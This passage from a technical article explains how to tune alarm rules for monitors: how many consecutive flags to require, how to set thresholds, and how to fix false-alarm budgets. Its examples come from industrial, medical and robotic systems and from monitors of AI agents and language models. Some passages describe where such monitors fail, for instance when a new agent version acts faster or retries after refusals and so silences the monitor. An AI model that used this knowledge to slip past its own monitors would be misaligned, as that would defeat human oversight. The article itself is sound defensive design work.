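| 4 | 0.06 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 262 | 2,621 |

The nth count adds $1/d^n$ cycles of delay to each hazard, so it is worth adding only if

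$$c < \frac{d^n}{r}\left(\frac{1}{E_{n-1}(p)} - \frac{1}{E_n(p)}\right)$$

Raising n from 3 to 4, for example, avoids 1.13 false alarms per 10,000 cycles and adds 1.52 cycles of delay. Dividing 1.13 by 1.52 gives the boundary of 0.74.

Each boundary is about 22 times the one below it, so a rough estimate of c is usually enough. If the designer is unsure, a count slightly too high is often a smaller mistake than one slightly too low. At c = 5, an on count of 4 gives a loss a third higher than the best choice does, while an on count of 2 gives a loss 80% higher and a single flag gives one over 25 times as high.

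A weaker monitor should use a lower on count at the same c, because each increase in the count delays its alarm more. At d = 0.6, an on count of 3 is best only when c is between 0.15 and 4.9 false alarms per undetected cycle. Clustered false flags raise the best on count. If 70% of false flags are followed by another, as in the earlier example, the best count at c = 5 and d = 0.9 rises from 3 to 6. The total loss at n = 6 is equivalent to 69 false alarms per 10,000 cycles, compared with 92 at n = 3. Counts of 5 and 7 are almost as good as 6.

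### Irreversible actions and tiered responses

The cost rule assumes that damage grows steadily while a hazard goes undetected. But if an agent deletes a database in one action, all the damage comes in the first cycle. A monitor that checks each action before it runs blocks 90% of such deletions with an on count of 1 and almost none with an on count of 2. An on count of 1 also produces about 476 more false alarms per 10,000 cycles. If an agent attempts one deletion in that time, an on count of 1 is better when a deletion is worse than about 529 false alarms.

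Losing a database without a backup is easily bad enough to justify responding to a single flag if a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but it may not be if every false alarm interrupts an engineer. The designer can therefore use *tiered responses*, with a minor response after one flag and more disruptive ones after several. For example, Codex and Claude Code block one action after one refusal but interrupt the whole run only after three in a row.

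The cost rule gives a starting count for each response. Suppose an undetected cycle causes ten minutes of repair work, and the monitor is the one in the table above:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Undetected cycle, in false alarms | Best on count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the action for a second automatic check | 1 second | 600 | 1 |
| Page an engineer | 5 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| End the run and discard its work | 1 hour | 0.17 | 4 |

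Each count is chosen as if its response were the only one. If holding the action prevents most of the damage, an undetected cycle does less damage by the time the engineer is due to be paged, so the higher tiers can wait longer.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* examined a related choice between two responses. A bank that suspects fraud can block a customer's card, or it can phone the customer, which takes more staff time but causes less annoyance if the suspicion is wrong. The paper's method uses the predicted probability of a bad outcome to decide first whether to raise an alarm and then which one. In its tests, the second alarm cost 20% more to act on but half as much in compensation when it was false. Using both alarms beat using the better one alone only when compensation was high enough for that difference to matter. An extra tier is therefore worth its complexity only if the cost of a false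 alarm differs greatly between the responses.

### Setting up the simulation

A simulation can include the clustering, varied hazards and deadlines that the formulas leave out:

1. Model the quiet periods, preferably by replaying the monitor's verdicts on harmless work. Artificial flags should cluster as the real ones do. For p = 0.05 with 70% of false flags followed by another, the simulated monitor flags 70% of cycles after a flag and 1.6% after an unflagged cycle.
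2. Model the hazards, including how misses cluster, how long hazards last and when they do harm. Durations should vary as they do in real incidents.
3. Run every combination of on count, off count and score threshold over the same simulated periods.
4. Discard the combinations that exceed the false-alarm budget.
5. Plot the detection delay of the rest against the share of hazards with no alarm before the harm, and choose one.
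6. Freeze the choice and test it on data that played no part in making it.

The third step matters because the best threshold depends on the on count, so De Negri and colleagues reset the threshold for each count. Suppose healthy and hazardous scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and a threshold with p = 0.05 gives d = 0.6. In the next table, each on count has its own threshold, set to produce one false alarm per 8,420 cycles.

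| On count n | False-flag rate | Hit rate | Delay, threshold reset | Delay, threshold fixed at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 4% | 26.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 35% | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 60% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 10.7% | 74% | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 83% | 9.1 | 29.7 |

At an equal rate of false alarms, requiring only a single flag is by far the slowest rule, and counts of 3 to 5 are almost equally fast. With the threshold fixed, a single flag is fastest but produces a false alarm every 20 cycles. The gain from higher counts again depends on independent scores and can vanish when scores are clustered, as it did for De Negri and colleagues' probes.

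The search also needs a safeguard against very long off counts. An alarm that never clears is recorded as only one false alarm, so a search that measures only how often alarms start will tend to choose the longest off count available. To prevent this, the designer should limit the share of quiet time spent in alarm. An alarm that was already on when a hazard began should get no credit for detecting it.

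### Setting a false-alarm budget

A false-alarm budget is easier to judge in alarms per day than as a percentage. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), on detecting attacks on process plants, considers a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. A detector that makes decisions less often raises fewer false alarms a day at the same rate.

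*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on monitors that read a language model's internal activity, describes two ways to choose a threshold. The first detects as many hazards as possible within a false-alarm budget. The second assigns a benefit to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then maximises the difference. The first is more practical because the designer need not know how often hazards occur or how much harm they do. The second is still a useful check, because a budget that looks reasonable can imply an absurd trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. In the first table, a budget of one false alarm per 100,000 cycles would require n = 4, which is the best choice only if a cycle of undetected hazard is less than 0.74 times as bad as a false alarm.

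A single false-alarm budget for all tasks may hide a group of tasks with constant false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests limiting the false-alarm rate in the worst group or giving each group its own budget. The paper did not test either option because several groups had too few examples. A designer with too few examples can at least list the false alarms by type of task before approving a setting.

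A recording of N quiet cycles with no false alarms puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/N on the true rate per cycle, which gives the earlier figure of one in 3,300 for 10,000 cycles. If the true rate is q and alarms are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^N$, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A single false alarm raises the upper limit to about 4.7/N.

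The limit is less reliable for a setting chosen because its recording had no false alarms. Among hundreds of combinations, some will have none by luck, which is one reason for the final test on new data. Simulation can generate enough flags to avoid small samples altogether. Estimating a rate of one in 8,420 cycles to within about 10% takes roughly 400 false alarms, or 3.4 million cycles. However, more cycles can't correct a simulation whose flags cluster less than the real ones.

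### Early work on joint tuning and time to hazard

*Fire Now, Fire Later* was an early example of tuning the on count and the threshold together. It used records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits, in which each event is one cycle. It searched combinations of a threshold and an on count from 1 to 7, using cases that had not trained the prediction model, and then tested on the most recent 20% of cases.

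For a case that would have ended badly, the cost of an alarm was the cost of the intervention plus any damage it came too late to prevent. For a false alarm, it was the cost of the intervention plus any compensation. Adding the on count reduced the average cost by 20% or more under some of these cost settings. Under most, the search returned an on count of 1, so adding it had no effect. An on count above 1 was therefore sometimes useful but not a good default for these records.

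In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) focused on the time available for a response. An artificial pancreas measures blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the patient's insulin. The researchers simulated 882 controller faults, such as frozen readings or extreme doses, for each of 20 virtual patients. *Time to hazard* is the time from the start of the fault to the dangerous state, and *reaction time* is the time from the alarm to that state.

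As with bedside alarms, the time available to raise the alarm is the time to hazard minus the response time. If a fault becomes dangerous after 40 minutes and takes 10 to correct, the alarm must go off within 30 minutes, or six five-minute cycles. With d = 0.9 and independent misses, an on count of 3 raises the alarm in time in 95% of cases, and an on count of 4 does so in 79%.

Zhou and colleagues also added the risk from hazards caused by false alarms to the risk from missed hazards. Their monitor changes the insulin dose automatically, so a needless correction can push a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level. The monitor predicted hazards well, but its corrections prevented only 54% of potential hazards.

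One 2026 study went further by recording its alarm thresholds before anyone evaluated the test data, and another by restarting simulated failures from many points to find out when a response could still help.

### A network monitor that missed nearly half the changes

A simulation in *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (Woo, 2026) shows that stricter alarm rules can remove most false alarms and still be a poor choice. Woo simulated five channels that can disturb one another, like markets in which automatic trades in one affect prices in another. Every 5 periods, the monitor tested the 20 possible links between channels, using the latest 250 periods of data. In 40 simulated histories, links appeared at period 600 of 1,000. Another 40 histories had no links.

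| Score threshold | Tests in a row | Quiet histories with a false alarm | Median delay, in periods | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2 | 90% | 208 | 0 of 40 |
| 3.09 | 2 | 28% | 255 | 4 of 40 |
| 3.09 | 4 | 23% | 265 | 5 of 40 |
| 3.72 | 2 | 15% | 283 | 16 of 40 |
| 3.72 | 3 | 10% | 278 | 18 of 40 |

The strictest rule cut the share of quiet histories with a false alarm from 90% to 10%, but it missed 18 of the 40 changes. Most of the improvement came from the score threshold. With the threshold at 3.09, raising the on count from 2 to 4 reduced the number of quiet histories with a false alarm only from 11 to 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Consecutive tests share 245 of their 250 periods, so a second or third exceedance adds little new evidence.

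The on count may help more than that comparison suggests. Of the histories with a change, 8 had a false alarm before it, and doubling the on count reduced that number to 1. Doubling also added 10 periods to the median delay, which is the time two more tests take. With 40 histories of each kind, the simulation is too small to determine how much the on count contributes. Even the loosest setting, which missed no changes, is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%.

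At the strictest threshold, the detection delay seems to fall slightly when the on count rises from 2 to 3. But Woo calculated both delays only from detected changes, and the monitor missed two more changes with a count of 3 than with a count of 2. The simulation also ended 400 periods after the change, so some alarms might have come later. A designer should therefore run the simulation long enough to tell slow detections from permanent misses.

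### Replaying blood pressure during surgery

A replay of surgical records found that waiting for two high scores in a row gave more early warnings than acting on one. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, used blood-pressure recordings from a hospital in Seoul. Every five minutes, a model predicted how far and for how long the patient's pressure would fall below 65 mmHg in the next 15 minutes. Zhao compared three rules:

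- a threshold rule, which gives an alert when the predicted deficit is high enough;
- a two-in-a-row rule, which needs two high predictions five minutes apart;
- a hysteresis rule, which clears the alert only when the prediction falls below half the level that started it.

Each rule had budgets of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 false alerts per hour. For every rule and budget, Zhao chose the threshold that caught the most episodes in one group of patients. Zhao then recorded digital fingerprints of the models and thresholds and tested them unchanged on other patients. These are the results at the middle budget for the model with the most detailed pressure history:

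| Rule | Episodes warned of in advance | Alerts that gave an early warning | False alerts per hour | All alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Two in a row | 16.3% | 14.0% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Hysteresis | 13.1% | 11.0% | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The two-in-a-row rule could catch more episodes because Zhao reset the threshold for each rule. It also came closer to using its full budget on the new patients, so part of its advantage may come from raising more false alerts. Its median warning was 6 minutes. The ranking changed with a simple score based only on the latest pressure. With that score, the two-in-a-row rule raised no alerts, while the other two rules caught 1.9% of episodes.

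The false-alert figures understate how often staff would have been interrupted, because Zhao's budget leaves out alerts that came after an episode had begun or that repeated an earlier warning. These excluded alerts made up about 60% of all alerts under the threshold rule. The best rule misses five out of six episodes, so Zhao's conclusion that none of the rules gives clinically reliable early warning is fair.

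Zhao also warns that the recordings include the effects of treatment. If an anaesthetist notices a falling pressure and gives a drug in time, the episode never appears in the data. An alert just before the drug would count as false, even though it was right. A replay can't show whether the patient would have done better if the staff had acted on a new alert.

Recordings of AI agents have the same problem when a reviewer or user blocked some of the actions. The recording shows what the agent did after the refusal, but not the damage the blocked action would have caused. Designers can label blocked actions by hand, or rerun them in a sealed test environment where they can't do real damage.

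### A robot monitor whose alarms cost more than they saved

Unlike a replay, a simulator can return to the same moment and test what happens after a different response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran 128,340 continuations from saved moments, letting the robot proceed either directly or after a scripted recovery movement.

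Their simplest monitor counts how many checks have passed since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. Such a movement resets the count to zero, so the alarm threshold is an on count for a hand that has stopped moving. They set the threshold to interrupt 5% of successful attempts in one set of recordings, then tested it on another.

They calculated a *break-even false-alarm rate*, above which responding to alarms costs more than never responding. It applies to one response, stopping the attempt and starting again. The unit of cost is one reset, and a typical successful attempt takes time worth a tenth of that. For OpenVLA-OFT, the calculation goes as follows:

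- About 13.7% of attempts fail, or 0.159 failures for every success.
- The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets.
- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, including the replacement attempt. It cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures.

The break-even rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1% of successful attempts. All the rates in the table below are for stopping and resetting.

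| False-alarm rate | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even, perfect detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |
| Break-even, actual monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured, actual monitor | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than about 2% to 3% of successful attempts. The actual monitor's limit is much lower, because it detects failures late and misses some. Its measured rate of interrupting successful attempts was about 7 times the break-even rate for one robot model and 16 times for the other.

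When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery movement instead, the extra cost compared with never responding fell by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4 across the monitors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give no break-even rate for this response, so the percentages above should not be applied to it. In the two main tests, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never responding, with either response.

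They also tried choosing thresholds by cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the test. This may have been the right result, since the lowest-cost policy under the assumed costs was close to doing nothing. A rule that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, had almost the same cost as never responding and a much lower cost than the movement monitor. Such simple rules are worth including in designers' own comparisons.

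These results depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so an undetected step counted as only about a thousandth of a reset. Each undetected step can do far more harm when a robot can break something or an agent can delete data, so more false alarms are acceptable in those cases. Alarms also had a net benefit in some tests where failures were more common. For example, one monitor slightly reduced the total harm from failures and false alarms when 34% of attempts failed.

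The restarts also show when an alarm would have been useful. In half of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, the scripted movement had at least an even chance of success at some point. The last such point came at a median of step 64, but the movement monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average. Designers of similar systems should set the deadline for alarms in simulation at the last recoverable moment, even if the failure becomes visible much later.

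### How tuning goes wrong

Simulated hazards are often too long and too easy to detect. In the earlier table of missed hazards, an on count of 3 misses 0.5% of ten-cycle hazards at d = 0.9 but 78% of three-cycle hazards at d = 0.6. Staged hazards are particularly likely to be too easy if the designer writes obvious examples or keeps only those that the monitor flags. Repeating the sweep with hazards half as long and a lower hit rate can show which settings work only in the original version, so that the designer can avoid them.

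The boundaries in the cost rule are inversely proportional to the hazard rate, so a wrong guess about the rate shifts them. If hazards occur once per 1,000 cycles instead of once per 10,000, an on count of 3 is best only when an undetected cycle is between 0.07 and 1.65 times as bad as a false alarm. At c = 5, the best on count drops from 3 to 2, and keeping it at 3 makes the loss about a third higher than necessary. Hazard rates for AI agents are especially uncertain because serious incidents are rare. If a plausible range of rates gives different on counts, the designer can choose the one with the smallest loss across the range, or set a false-alarm budget instead.

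A threshold can also fail to carry over to new tasks. In *RESCUE*, one of the robot monitors, which reads the control model's internal activity, averaged 26.5% false alarms in the test against a target of 5%. *PrefixGuard* (2026), on predicting when AI agents will fail, reports the opposite problem. Of 48 test runs with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, 25 raised no alerts. Successful agents had reached the monitor's highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the 10% limit. An on count might help by requiring an agent to stay at that level before the monitor raises an alert, but only if failing agents stay there longer than successful ones.

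Tuning more settings can make the problem worse. In *Fire Now, Fire Later*, adding separate thresholds for early and late events sometimes raised costs on new cases. The search had found alarms that happened to lower costs in the tuning data, where a simpler rule would have raised none. Each additional setting gives the search another chance to fit such coincidences, so a designer with few recorded hazards should tune fewer settings.

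Finally, a new version of the monitored agent may take shorter actions, retry more often after a refusal or make mistakes that the old recordings don't contain. Modgil found that a change in speed alone can silence a monitor whose memory fades with clock time. The designer should replay harmless tasks and staged hazards with each new version before keeping the old counts.

Between versions, the number of flags gives an earlier warning than the number of alarms. At 10,000 cycles a day and p = 0.05, the designer would expect about 500 flags on a quiet day, with a typical variation of about 22 if the flags are independent. If p rises to 0.10, the total rises to about 1,000, which is obvious within a day. With an on count of 3, false alarms would rise from about one a day to nine, but a few noisy days could hide a smaller change. Clustered flags vary more from day to day, so the designer should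 first measure the normal variation in the system's records.
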